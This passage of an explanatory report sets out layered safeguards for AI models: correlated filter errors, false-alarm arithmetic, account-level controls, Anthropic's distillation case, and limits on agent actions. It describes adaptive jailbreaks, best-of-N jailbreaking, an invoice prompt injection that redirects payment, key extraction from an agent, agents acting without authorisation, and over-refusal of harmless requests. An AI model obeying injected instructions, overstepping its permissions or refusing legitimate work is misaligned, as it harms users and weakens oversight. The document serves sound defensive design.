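A filter's accuracy on its own was also a poor guide to how much protection it added. Yang extended the rules with a pack for cloud services, which cut their miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%. But the new rules caught nothing that a set of three judges had let through, so a company that paid for them because of their better standalone score would have been no safer.

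A list of rules and a language model don't always make a good pair. On a set of actions involving cloud systems, most of which the original rules didn't cover, the rules missed 53%. Even if its errors are independent, a layer like that lets through about half of what the other layer misses. On risky commands collected by another team, the errors of the rules and the judges were about midway between independent and fully coupled. Yang found no detectable correlation in the main data but doesn't claim to have established independence. Nobody in the study was trying to get around the checks, and an attacker who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them.

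Adding more filters of the same kind brings quickly diminishing returns. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine language models judged the same items, and all nine were wrong on 51 of them, or 5.1%. If their errors had been independent, the expected number of such items would have been less than one. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, so a standard statistical formula puts the panel's value at 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent votes. By the same formula, a hundred such judges would be equivalent to about 2.5. These models were general-purpose evaluators rather than guard models, so the figures indicate a risk for layered filters but are not estimates for any real filter.

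Alotaibi and Ahmed traced much of the overlap in safeguards' errors to the requests themselves rather than to shared training data or design. They put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small open model from 2023, and ran an automated attack that adapted to each safeguard. Some harmful requests were easier to get answered than others, whichever safeguard was in place, and this difference explained about 71% of the correlation among the six safeguards other than the guard model. Two runs of the same attack with no safeguard agreed with each other about as closely as any pair of safeguards did.

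On a second model that refuses more readily, difficulty explained only 34%, and Yang's estimates for the judges range from 32% to 62%. The share explained by difficulty is therefore uncertain, but it is probably large enough that choosing a different type of filter would still leave some overlap.

Alotaibi and Ahmed also attacked the assembled stack instead of calculating its strength from the individual layers. Without the guard model, the six remaining layers let through 57% of attacks, compared with the 47% predicted from separate tests of each layer. The best of the six let through 65% on its own, so adding the other five reduced the rate by about 7 percentage points. The full stack, including the guard model, let through 2%. The guard model alone let through 3%, and the difference is too small to count as an improvement in 300 attempts.

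The stack also refused far more harmless requests than the layers' separate results had implied. In a test set of 100 harmless requests that closely resembled harmful ones, it refused 83 rather than the expected 60. Every layer had allowed the additional 23 when tested alone. Some layers alter the prompt or the way the model responds, so together they can cause refusals that none of them causes alone.

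These were mostly weak safeguards around small, old models, so the percentages are a poor guide to how a commercial system would perform today. But testing the layers separately underestimated both successful attacks and false alarms, which is a good reason to distrust any figure calculated by multiplying the layers' separate results if nobody has checked it against the whole stack.

### What one flag is worth

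When harmful requests are extremely rare, most flags can be false alarms even if the filters flag very few exchanges. Suppose that 10 million exchanges pass through a provider's filters and 100 of them are harmful. If the filters flag 0.05% of all exchanges, the rate that Anthropic measured for its final system, they produce 5,000 flags. Only 2% of those flags are correct if the filters catch all 100 harmful exchanges, and 1% if they miss half.

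Catching more of the harmful exchanges cannot raise this ceiling, because it equals the share of exchanges that are harmful (0.001%) divided by the share that are flagged (0.05%). With 100 harmful exchanges in 10 million, the filters could flag at most 200 exchanges if half of the flags are to be correct. The figure of 100 is invented. If there were 1,000 harmful exchanges, the ceiling would be 20%, which would still mean at least four false alarms for every correct flag.

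The same numbers can be used to estimate how many false alarms an extra layer adds for each additional harmful exchange it catches. Suppose the first filter catches 90 of the 100 harmful exchanges, and the provider adds an equally good one with its own false alarms. If the two filters' misses are independent, the second catches 9 of the remaining 10 and adds about 4,900 false alarms, or roughly 550 for each additional catch. If it misses 60% of what the first filter missed, it catches 4, and the ratio rises to more than 1,200 false alarms for each additional catch.

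Whether 2% is good enough depends on what the provider does after a flag. Wrongly stopping one answer delays and frustrates a chemist. If the provider automatically banned every flagged account, and each flag came from a different account, at least 4,900 of the 5,000 banned customers would have done nothing wrong. A score that justifies interrupting an answer is therefore far from enough to justify a ban by itself.

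Requiring a second check before a ban helps the provider, because an account is banned only if both checks flag it. If the second check cleared 99% of the 4,900 harmless exchanges flagged by the first filter and confirmed 90% of the harmful ones, 49 innocent and 90 guilty accounts would remain, and about 65% of the bans would be correct. Those figures are optimistic, because a second filter similar to the first would probably flag far more than 1% of the same harmless exchanges.

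Human reviewers have information that the filter lacks, but their time is limited. At five minutes per flag, 5,000 flags take about 417 hours, or more than ten working weeks for one person. That person would find, on average, one real case in every 50 flags, and people doing that kind of work may start to approve everything out of habit.

A filter that hands difficult cases to people can also look better in tests than it is. One judge in Yang's study answered "review" for 47 of the 560 dangerous actions, instead of blocking or allowing them. The judge's miss rate is 1.4% if those answers count as catches and 9.8% if they count as misses. The lower figure is right only if somebody reviews the cases and stops the actions in time.

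### Why no stack is perfect for every policy

For some policies, no amount of layering or better engineering can remove all errors. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) prove this in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, using mostly decades-old results from the theory of computation.

Their definitions are simple:

- A policy is a set of forbidden texts.
- A guard is a program that always finishes and either blocks or passes the text. It is exact if it blocks every forbidden text and passes every permitted one.
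- A policy is decidable if some algorithm can take any text whatever and always finish with the right answer about whether the policy forbids it.

The theorem is that if a model can produce every finite text, an exact guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable.

An exact guard exists if and only if some algorithm can decide whether the policy forbids any given text. If such an algorithm exists, it can serve as the guard. Conversely, suppose we have an exact guard. To check a given text, we can search through the model's possible prompts and random choices until one of them produces that text. The search always ends because the model can produce any text. We then run the guard on the result, and its answer correctly tells us whether the policy forbids the text.

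A few lines of code can exactly enforce a ban on a list of phrases, but no algorithm can exactly enforce a ban on programs that would ever take a harmful action. For any program, we can write a second one that simulates the first without letting it touch anything, then deletes a file if the simulation finishes. The second program is harmful exactly when the first one eventually finishes, so we could use a perfect guard against harmful programs to determine whether any program finishes. That would solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved in 1936 no algorithm can do.

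For an undecidable policy, every guard gives the wrong verdict on infinitely many texts, and a guard that lets no forbidden text through must block infinitely many permitted ones. Adding layers doesn't change this. A stack of filters with a fixed rule for combining their verdicts is itself a program, so the theorem also applies to the stack.

The proof depends on the assumption that a model can produce every finite text. Real models stop at some maximum length, so they have a finite number of possible outputs. In principle, an enormous table could hold the right verdict for each one, so an exact guard exists. But for an undecidable policy, there is no general method for building the right table from the length limit, and the proof does not establish how much computation such a guard would need.

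The theorem also doesn't set a minimum error rate in practice, as Amer and colleagues point out, because infinitely many errors can still be very rare. For example, a guard could block everything except a list of permitted answers that covers 99.99% of the permitted answers a model gives in ordinary use. It would never let a forbidden text through and would hardly ever block a permitted one. Such a list always exists, although again there is no general method for compiling it. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that filters don't work, or that a particular filter must fail often.

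A low average error is less reassuring against attackers, because they choose their requests. If a fraction α of all uses comes from attackers, who succeed with probability σ and do damage of at least λ each time, the expected loss per use is at least α × σ × λ, however rarely the guard makes mistakes with everyone else. This holds even for decidable policies. Amer and colleagues therefore recommend specifying an acceptable error rate, for a stated kind of use and a stated attacker, rather than a rule of the form "the system must never output X" when X depends on meaning or effect. An absolute rule can still work for actions, because software that sees every action an agent is about to take, and can stop each one, can enforce a ban on a specified set of actions exactly.

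## How do controls tighten when an account looks risky?

A filter that judges one exchange at a time can miss harm spread over many. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes among its threats a user who combines individually permissible steps from different sessions, accounts and products into a cyberattack. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives another example, best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt, hoping one will work.

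If a filter misses each variation of a request with a probability of 1%, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of 200 variations gets through is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. The filter would still block about 198 requests on the same subject from the same account, which software can easily detect by counting them.

### Copying a model one harmless prompt at a time

Every request in a distillation attack may look harmless. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI laboratories of copying Claude's abilities through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Of the more than 16 million exchanges it reported, it attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

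In a typical prompt, the user told Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its insights with complete reasoning. Any company might send that prompt about its own sales figures, but hundreds of coordinated accounts sent variations of it tens of thousands of times, all targeting the same narrow ability.

Counting requests per account would not have been enough to find all of this. The 16 million exchanges were spread over 24,000 accounts, an average of about 670 each, which isn't obviously suspicious for a programmer. The distribution was uneven, though. Moonshot used only hundreds of accounts, so it must have averaged more than 3,400 exchanges on each. It also used several types of account, which made the campaign harder to recognise as one operation.

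Anthropic connected DeepSeek's accounts through their shared payment methods, identical traffic patterns and coordinated timing. MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. Anthropic has since built classifiers to detect such patterns, and it shares technical indicators with other laboratories and cloud companies.

The attributions to particular laboratories rest on private records such as IP addresses and request metadata, so outsiders can't easily check them. Anthropic also competes with the laboratories it accused and used the case to argue for export controls on chips. The accusations have some outside support. Anthropic says that other companies saw the same actors on their platforms in some cases. OpenAI, which is also a competitor, told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had found ways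 around its access restrictions to harvest answers, according to the law and policy site Just Security.

Finding the accounts didn't end the copying, because the laboratories bought access from resellers who replaced each banned account with a new one. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying with unrelated customers' requests. At 50 requests per account per day, a network of that size could send a million requests a day without any single account looking unusual. A useful limit therefore has to apply to the whole group of linked accounts.

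### How sure a provider should be

Providers can respond to suspicion with anything from a more careful answer to a ban. A simple way to choose is to compare the harm that a response prevents with what it costs innocent users. The response is worthwhile if p × H is greater than (1 − p) × C, which is the same as:

p > C / (C + H)

Here p is the probability that the user is misusing the model, H is the harm the response prevents if they are, and C is the burden it places on an innocent user. H and C should count only what the response adds beyond the next milder one.

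Suppose that holding back an answer for a few seconds costs an innocent user 1 unit and prevents 999 units of harm by a guilty one. It is worth doing whenever p is above 0.1%. If a ban costs an innocent user 1,000 units and prevents 250 units beyond what milder measures already prevent, the provider should be more than 80% sure. (All of these units are invented.)

Banning an account often prevents less than it seems to, because an attacker with 20,000 accounts loses little when one is closed. An innocent customer who is banned usually has no other account to use.

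OpenAI doesn't publish its exact enforcement thresholds, so the middle column of this table is a suggestion based on the rule above.

| Response | Evidence that should be enough | What a mistake costs the user |
|---|---|---|
| Safer answer, without the dangerous details | The wording of one request | A less useful answer |
| Refusal | One request that clearly breaks a written rule | No answer, and time spent rephrasing |
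| Rerouting to a less capable model | A classifier's flag on one request | A weaker answer |
| Stricter boundary for the account | Several flags that the user's ordinary work doesn't explain | Refusals of requests that other users can make |
| Rate limit | Unusual volume, even if each request is harmless | Delays, and large jobs that fail |
| Pause for review | A strong sign that serious harm is under way | An interrupted task, perhaps for hours |
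| Suspension | A review of the account's history, with a chance to appeal | Loss of the service |

The order isn't strict. A rate limit that only slows a huge batch of requests can be milder than a boundary that stops a security engineer from doing her job. A pause can be very short, or it can stop an agent in the middle of a long task, as some of OpenAI's monitors do.

If a company builds an app on OpenAI's models, thousands of its customers may send requests through the same API account, and suspending it because of one customer would cut off all of them. OpenAI lets such companies attach a "safety identifier" to each request so that it can restrict the individual customer instead.

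### When repeated flags mislead

Waiting for more flags is the natural way to become surer about an account. Suppose 1 account in 1,000 is misusing a model, and the filters flag a misusing account in half of all weeks and an innocent one in 1% of weeks. After a flag in one week, the chance that the account is misusing the model is only about 5%. After flags in three weeks running, it is over 99%, if an account's false alarms are independent from week to week.

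For some innocent users, flags in different weeks aren't independent. Say that 1 account in 200 belongs to a security professional whose legitimate work triggers the filters as often as real misuse does. Among accounts flagged in three consecutive weeks, there are then five security professionals for every attacker, and the chance that such an account is misusing the model falls from over 99% to about 17%. Another month of flags would hardly change this, because the flags don't distinguish the two groups.

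A provider needs evidence beyond the flagged activity, such as who the user works for or whether they own the system they are testing. This is a reason to ask the user for more information before banning them. OpenAI does this in some cases by prompting the user to apply to a programme for verified users. It calls enforcement against whole accounts "a coarse tool" for dual-use work and acknowledges that its automated systems may flag valuable defensive research.

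### OpenAI's cyber safeguards from February to September 2026

OpenAI's safeguards against cyberattacks show how a provider can combine these responses. In February 2026 the company released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability under its risk framework. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes the original safeguards. The company trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as those to steal credentials. It also used classifiers to look for suspicious activity and sent high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, an older model with weaker cyber skills.

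Rerouting suits ambiguous requests because the user still gets an answer. A programmer whose harmless request triggers the classifier may lose little if the older model, GPT-5.2, can do the job, while an attacker loses access to the newer model's extra skill. Rerouting offers much less protection if the older model can also help with the attack. Users who don't know about rerouting may also blame the newer model for the older one's mistakes. OpenAI showed the name of the responding model in its API logs, but at first only an alpha version of its command-line tool displayed a notice of rerouting.

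For GPT-5.6, OpenAI added activation classifiers, which work on the same principle as Anthropic's probe. If the model's internal activations suggest that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the text being sent to the user while a separate check examines it. The system then either resumes the text or blocks it. OpenAI must retrain the classifiers for each model because the patterns differ between models. It reserves this system for higher-risk uses.

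GPT-6 Astra, released in September, kept this system alongside a monitor that covers all conversations. Like OpenAI's biology filter, the monitor pairs fast topic classifiers with a slower reasoning model, and it blocks high-risk answers on cybersecurity as well. For users outside the verified programme, it also restricts some dual-use help that the model's training would allow, including large-scale automated searches for security holes.

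OpenAI says in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it improved how Astra's safeguards handle context across conversations. For accounts it considers higher risk, its monitors use more context and the model becomes stricter.

OpenAI trained this stricter behaviour into the model as a second refusal boundary that the company can switch on, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). It rules out most of the dual-use cyber help that the standard boundary permits. Two people can therefore ask Astra the same question about a security hole and get different answers because of their accounts' histories. An attacker whose account is correctly judged risky can't use innocent wording to get the same help as everyone else, but a user who is misjudged can't fix the problem by rephrasing, because the wording didn't cause it.

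The last layer is offline detection, which examines account activity after it has happened. An account that reaches a risk threshold may get a deeper automated review and, in some cases, a human one. OpenAI looks for patterns such as repeated attempts to chain exploits (working methods of attack through security holes). It may then monitor the account more closely, block more of its requests, restrict its access to advanced capabilities, or suspend it.

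### What a 91.5% refusal rate measures

OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in its cyber jailbreak tests (95% confidence interval 88.4% to 94.4%), compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol (53.9% to 64.1%). Chance is very unlikely to explain such a large improvement on these particular prompts. The older GPT-5.5 refused 57%, so nearly all of the progress came with Astra.

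OpenAI ran the tests without the classifiers it uses in production, so the results reflect only the model's trained refusals. They don't measure how often an attacker would get past the whole system or how much protection the other layers add.

The comparison also favours newer models. Other AI models wrote the prompts, with instructions to jailbreak GPT models, and OpenAI says it designed the prompts to defeat its earlier models, so they will work better against Sol than against a later model. OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker model it had kept out of Astra's training, which makes it less likely that Astra merely learned to recognise one attacker's style. But the set is fixed, so it doesn't test Astra against somebody who studies its refusals and adapts. OpenAI tested that separately with automated attackers that change their approach over several turns, and reports an improvement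 there too.

A test made up only of forbidden requests can't detect excessive caution, since a model that refused everything would score 100%. GPT-6 Luna, the smallest model in the family, refused 87.5% of the cyber prompts, compared with 79.8% for the more capable GPT-6 Sol. OpenAI warns that some of Luna's higher scores may reflect a general tendency to refuse requests, including legitimate ones.

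Astra's cyber score is also the lowest of its five scores on these fixed jailbreak tests. The other four, for biology and violence, range from 94.7% to 98.3%. OpenAI considers the model most dangerous in cybersecurity, where its own refusals are weakest, so the other layers matter most there.

A refusal rate on individual prompts doesn't measure protection against harm spread across conversations. An attacker whose every request is permissible doesn't need a jailbreak, and the rate would not change if OpenAI's account monitoring stopped working.

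### From account-level to request-level checks

OpenAI said in its documentation for GPT-5.3-Codex that it planned to move from account-level safety checks to request-level ones "in most cases". Under an account-level check, suspicion about some of a user's activity can affect the rest of it. OpenAI told users who had lost access to GPT-5.3-Codex that they could regain it by joining the programme for verified users, so a flag could evidently affect much more than a single request. A request-level check would send only the risky request to the weaker model. A programmer whose test of a login page was flagged could still use the stronger model to fix a spreadsheet.

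OpenAI's reason for the change was that the verified programme may not suit everyone, and the company wanted very few users to need it. The change would also limit the damage from false positives, since each would affect only one answer. However, a check confined to the current request can't detect best-of-N jailbreaking or an attack split into harmless pieces.

By September OpenAI was checking individual requests but still treating some accounts more strictly. This may be consistent with the plan, which allowed for exceptions. An account's history can affect how strictly the system checks each request without deciding the outcome by itself. A higher-risk user who asked for help with a spreadsheet would still get it from the best model. If the same user asked a borderline question about an exploit, the system would refuse, though it might answer another user. The history would then matter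 mainly when a request is ambiguous, which is also when the provider most needs extra information.

### Restrictions that users can't see

An attacker who sees a restriction knows to change tactics, by rewording a refused request or switching accounts after a ban. A provider might therefore prefer to give suspicious users worse answers without telling them.

In June 2026, Anthropic tried keeping Claude Fable 5 available but making it less effective when a request concerned the development of frontier language models, such as building the infrastructure to train one. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the model's system card, where the possible methods included changing the user's prompt, adjusting the model's activations and applying a small amount of extra training. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated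 in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

The hidden limits applied to a type of research, which people may do without intending to copy Claude. According to the system card, the restrictions on distillation were visible, like those on cybersecurity and biology. Homeland Security Newswire's *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself*, however, describes the hidden limits as aimed at people suspected of trying to replicate Anthropic's technology.

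Anthropic argued that its terms already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, and that enforcing them through safeguards avoided helping "the actors most willing to violate these terms". Critics objected to both the secrecy and the restriction itself. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes the open-model researcher Nathan Lambert, who called it "appalling" to lose access for his work in an underhand way. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI argued that Anthropic was concentrating power by using its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* reports that critics also worried about paying for a model that didn't do what they expected.

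Secrecy also makes errors harder to find. At 0.03% of traffic, 3,000 of every 10 million exchanges would get a weakened answer. A user flagged by mistake would probably conclude that the model was bad at the task and wouldn't know to report a false positive. The provider would lose one of its main ways of finding classifier errors, and researchers who compare models could unknowingly publish misleading results.

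Anthropic reversed the policy within days. "We made the wrong tradeoff, and we apologize for not getting the balance right," a spokesperson told Goldman. The company kept the restriction but made it visible, so that users would learn when Fable 5 refused a request or passed it to a less capable model. It also warned that users might experience more false positives while it refined the classifiers. (A US government order led Anthropic to suspend the model soon afterwards, for different reasons.)

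A provider can tell users that it has restricted an answer while keeping its detection methods and thresholds secret. The argument for secrecy has some force, because attackers learn from refusals and would learn something from this notice too. But anyone running thousands of accounts could probably discover the restriction without the notice, by sending the same question from several accounts and comparing the answers. An ordinary user with one account can't make that comparison.

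### The privacy cost of keeping records

Software can't find a pattern across many requests if the provider deletes each one immediately. Before June 2026, some business customers had "zero data retention" agreements, under which Anthropic did not keep their prompts and answers. On 9 June, it began requiring 30 days of retention for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on every platform that offers them. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* points out that the new rule overrode existing agreements for those two models, with no way to opt out. The rule made no difference to consumer accounts, since Anthropic already kept their conversations.

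Anthropic says its staff can't read stored conversations by default. If an automated system flags something as potentially harmful, a small group of approved reviewers can open it, and each access is recorded in a log they can't alter. The data is deleted after 30 days unless it has been flagged or the law requires Anthropic to keep it. Flagged content can be kept for up to two years, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*.

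Some customers objected to the records being kept at all, whatever the rules for reading them. Legal duties may prevent banks, hospitals and law firms from leaving confidential material with a supplier. Attackers can steal stored data, and courts can demand it. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models with private puzzles, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because the data retention rule would have exposed its questions. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that Microsoft restricted internal use of the models.

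Anthropic replied that it had found real misuse, including thefts of business customers' credentials, and that such theft was hard to detect without monitoring traffic. This argument is reasonable, since a stolen key can get past both the identity check and the content filters, so an account isn't safe just because the customer is trustworthy.

In September, after discussions with more than 100 business customers, Anthropic announced a compromise called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. The records stay in cloud storage that the customer controls, and automated systems check them there for misuse. OpenAI had previewed a similar system, Private Safety Processing, which sends OpenAI a label for the type of activity but not the content. Both designs still need software that can read the data. When the companies announced them, neither had explained in detail how that would work or published an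 independent audit.

Anthropic's *Covered Models* shows that the 30-day retention minimum was still the default in November 2026 and also covered the newer Fable 5.2, so Willing's headline overstates the change. Eligible customers could use the models without retention for a limited time while Anthropic phased in the new system. Real-time classifiers still check these customers' requests, but Anthropic has no stored history to search for patterns that emerge over time. Until the new system is working, the exemption also applies to requests a thief makes with one of these customers' keys.

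## How are the actions of an AI agent limited?

An agent can do serious damage even when a filter approves every sentence of the conversation. The Australian Signals Directorate guidance describes an agent that has write access to files across a company's devices so that it can install security patches. A malicious insider asks it to apply the latest patch and clean up the firewall logs, which sounds like routine maintenance. The agent installs the patch and deletes the logs, which investigators would need after a break-in. Its permissions allow both actions, and no control checks whether this employee may delete logs.

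Anyone who can give instructions to an agent with broad permissions of its own, like this one, can use those permissions. Many agents act through their user's login instead. Such an agent can do only what its user could, but that includes things the user never asked for.

Filters on text do little about either problem. Uber's Persona Guardrail checks a customer's request before the agent starts work and the response before the customer receives it. It doesn't inspect the agent's actions in between. Pal and colleagues don't try to stop attacks that hide instructions in documents, though they point out that their filter may still block a bad final response. But if the agent had already sent money, blocking the response would keep the customer from reading about the transfer without reversing it.

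### An invoice that asks for a payment

Suppose an employee in the accounts department tells an agent to summarise the 60 invoices in a folder. One file contains a request, addressed to any software that reads it, for an immediate payment to a particular bank account. The agent uses the employee's login, which allows payments of up to £10,000.

The employee's prompt is harmless, so an input filter passes it, and the summary may be harmless too. The company could also scan each file as the agent opens it, and the joint guidance recommends filters for prompt injection. But invoices are hard to filter because nearly every genuine one contains a request for payment to a bank account. The filter would have to distinguish a request to the accounts department from an instruction to the agent.

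This is an access problem in which the agent is the confused deputy. The stranger who wrote the file couldn't log in to the company's payment service, but if the agent follows the instruction in it, the stranger can use the employee's permissions through the agent. The company can limit what the agent can do after reading an invoice, even though it can't control what strangers write on one.

| Limit | Information it needs | When it stops the payment | When it fails to |
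|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated environment with a closed network | Which addresses the task requires | The payment service isn't among them | The agent uses that service for other work |
| Separate identity | What this agent's job is | The identity has no right to pay | The agent uses the employee's login |
| List of permitted tools | Which tools the task requires | The list has no payment tool | One agent both summarises and pays |
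| Policy engine | The task, the payee and the amount | A rule forbids payments during a summary, or to unknown accounts | The payment satisfies every rule |
| Reviewing model | The user's request and the proposed action | It recognises that a summary requires no payment | It misjudges the case |
| Human approval | The payee, the amount and the origin of the request | The employee notices that she never asked for a payment | She approves out of habit |
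| Means to halt the agent | That something has gone wrong | Somebody reacts before the money leaves | The payment takes two seconds |

To summarise invoices, the agent only needs permission to read one folder. If the company grants only that, the first three limits stop the payment even if nothing identifies the sentence in the file as an attack, so they are much more dependable here than a filter.

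If the employee instead tells the agent to pay the invoices that are due, the agent needs the payment tool, permission to make payments and a connection to the bank. The first three limits then have to let payments through, and they can't distinguish a correct payment from a wrong one. So the company has to rely on the controls further down the table, which need more information and make more mistakes.

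### The environment and the network

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on agents on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which AI systems took unauthorised actions. The advice is a blog post that formal guidance will eventually replace, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*.

The NCSC advises that agents always run in a sandbox, an isolated environment that controls which files, programs and network addresses they can reach. The network should block every connection by default, and the operator should allow only those the task requires. Turner, in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, describes four levels of network restriction, from an agent that can connect to anything to one that has no outside connection and uses a model that runs locally. A similar scale for hardware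 runs from an agent that shares a machine with other work to one on dedicated hardware.

The highest level is impractical for many jobs. An agent that compares suppliers' current prices needs the web, and nobody can list every useful site in advance. For such cases the NCSC suggests a proxy, a program that relays the agent's traffic and can interpret it well enough to hold unusual communications for manual approval. A proxy allows finer control than a list of permitted addresses. If such a list includes the company's email server, the agent can send the finished summary, but it can also email all 60 invoices to a stranger.

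The NCSC warns that an agent might escape its sandbox through a badly configured setting or a security hole, so it recommends several layers of isolation and regular configuration checks. Operators can also leave the sandbox open themselves. Scientific American reports that agents in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute contacted real people without breaking out, because the institute had deliberately enabled internet access.

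### An identity of its own

Both sets of official advice recommend giving each agent its own identity, separate from those of the people it works for. The company can then allow the invoice agent to read only one folder, regardless of what the employee is allowed to do. Its records will also show whether the agent or the employee opened a file.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend giving each agent its own cryptographic keys, listing agents and their roles in a trusted registry, and having services refuse any agent or key that isn't in the registry. For actions with serious consequences, an agent should get a credential only when it needs one. An agent also must not be able to extend its own permissions, or pass them to another agent without an expiry time and a record of who granted what.

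Short-lived credentials, such as keys that expire after an hour, limit how long a thief can use a stolen key. They do almost nothing against a prompt injection in the invoice, because the agent itself makes the payment while its credential is still valid. Narrowing the credential's permissions would help against that attack.

An agent can also work without holding a key. The NCSC suggests a proxy that adds the credential to each request after it leaves the agent, so no text can make the agent reveal the key. With such a proxy, METR's intruder, who obtained an API key by asking an agent for it, could not have taken the key and used it for three weeks. The intruder might still have run up charges through the agent while the server was open, because the proxy authorises whatever requests the agent sends.

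### Tools, arguments and rules

A list of permitted tools is the simplest limit on what an agent can do inside its environment. The joint guidance recommends that the list name specific versions as well as tools, because a tool that was safe when approved may change. Attackers also publish malicious tools under names that resemble those of real tools. Agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often, so the agencies want descriptions in a standard format without persuasive language.

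A company can also divide the tools among several agents. The guidance suggests roles such as "Reader" and "Actuator", with strict controls on what passes between them. In the invoice example, the Reader would open the files and have no ability to pay, and the Actuator would pay and never open a file. The handoff then has to be narrow. If the Reader can pass on free text, the sentence from the invoice can travel with it, but if it can pass only a supplier number, an invoice number and an amount, there is no field for the sentence to travel in. (A false amount would still fit.)

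A policy engine goes further by checking the arguments of each call, meaning the details that the agent fills in, such as the payee and the amount. For an agent that pays invoices, a company might allow a payment only if:

1. the user's task is to pay invoices;
2. the bank account matches the one in the company's own register of suppliers;
3. the amount matches an approved purchase order;
4. nobody has already paid that order.

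The stranger's bank account fails the second condition. An inflated bill from a real supplier fails the third, and a duplicate fails the fourth. None of these checks involves deciding whether the text in the file was malicious. However, the engine needs the supplier register, the purchase orders and the payment history, so an engine that receives only the tool's name and the amount can't apply most of the rules. A payment against a purchase order that somebody forged last month would satisfy all four conditions. (How much written rules can decide in general is a separate question.)

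The engine also has to check every call, not just the agent's permissions at start-up. The joint guidance recommends one central decision point for these checks.

### Permissions that follow from the task

Someone has to write all these rules, and an employee may give an agent dozens of different tasks in a week. Two research systems try to fit the permissions more closely to each task. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) classifies both as access-control systems that run inside the agent's own process.

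Progent uses written rules about tool names and arguments, much like the four conditions above, and the permissions can only become narrower while the agent works. For example, a company could let the agent read files and make payments at the start, then remove the payment permission once the agent opens a file from outside the company, and no later text could restore it.

One study tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt-injection attacks and defences, using an attack that adapts to the defence. Progent withstood the attack, which is encouraging but limited evidence because the study used a single attack template. Toyoda and colleagues describe the study as the only published adaptive test of any monitor of this kind.

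CaMeL treats the user's request as the only trusted source and derives from it the permissions the agent needs. It then enforces policies on control flow (which steps the agent takes) and data flow (where information from each source may go). For example, "Summarise these invoices" implies reading files and writing a summary but not making a payment, and text inside a file can't add a payment step.

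The data-flow policy matters more when the user does want the agent to make payments. A rule could allow a payee's account number to come from the supplier register but never from an invoice. The agent could then pay 60 bills, but it could not use the stranger's account number for any of them.

The main objection to this approach is that people often want an agent to act on what it reads. Suppose a user says "deal with the letter from the landlord", and the letter asks for a meter reading and a signed form, neither of which the user mentioned. A system that derives permissions only from the user's request has to refuse, ask the user, or start with permissions so broad that they protect little. Vaguer requests provide less to derive permissions from, but much of an agent's appeal is that users don't have to spell everything out.

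An agent with no tools would resist every attack in AgentDojo, so any claim about how many attacks such a system stops needs to include the share of ordinary tasks the agent still completes.

### Review by another model

A reviewing model can handle cases that nobody wrote a rule for. The joint guidance recommends a secondary agent that checks new tasks against policy before the first agent carries them out. In the invoice example, the reviewer needs both the employee's request and the proposed payment, which clearly don't match.

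It is harder to decide whether the reviewer should also read the invoice. The reviewer needs it to judge whether a payment matches the bill, but reading it exposes the reviewer to the same sentence that misled the first agent. One compromise is to give the reviewer only the invoice's number, supplier and amount, as separate fields.

A second reviewing model may add less protection than a set of written rules, because the language-model judges in Yang's tests tended to miss the same dangerous actions. A company with one reviewing model and no policy engine should probably work on the rules next.

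Some of OpenAI's automatic monitors can both hold back text and stop an agent partway through a long task. Stopping partway is much more disruptive than refusing at the start. If an agent has paid 30 of 60 invoices but hasn't yet updated the accounts, stopping it leaves the company with records that don't match its bank balance.

This is a reason to design an agent's work so that it can stop safely at any point. The joint guidance recommends keeping versions that the operator can return to, and building systems that keep some of their functions when others fail.

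### Approval by a person

The NCSC distinguishes three degrees of human involvement. With a human in the loop, a person approves each action before it happens. With a human on the loop, a person watches and can intervene. With a human out of the loop, nobody reviews the work.

Human approval soon stops being a useful safeguard if it is required for every action. To summarise 60 invoices, the agent has to open 60 files. At ten seconds per approval, the employee would spend ten minutes clicking "yes" to harmless requests, and the payment might be the 61st, when she may no longer be reading them closely. If only payments need approval, it is the only request she sees that morning, during a task that should produce none, and she has a good chance of noticing it.

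The person approving an agent's action also needs enough detail on the screen to judge it. If the prompt is only "Approve payment of £4,800?", she can't see who the payee is, whether the company has paid that account before, or that the request came from text in a file and not from her.

According to the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. An agent that has accepted the stranger's sentence as an instruction could also classify the payment as routine. The agencies suggest sorting actions by their likely impact and by whether anyone can reverse them. Several agents should have to agree on actions with moderate stakes, and high-stakes actions should also require a person's approval. The agencies also advise holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it, which would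 have stopped the patching agent.

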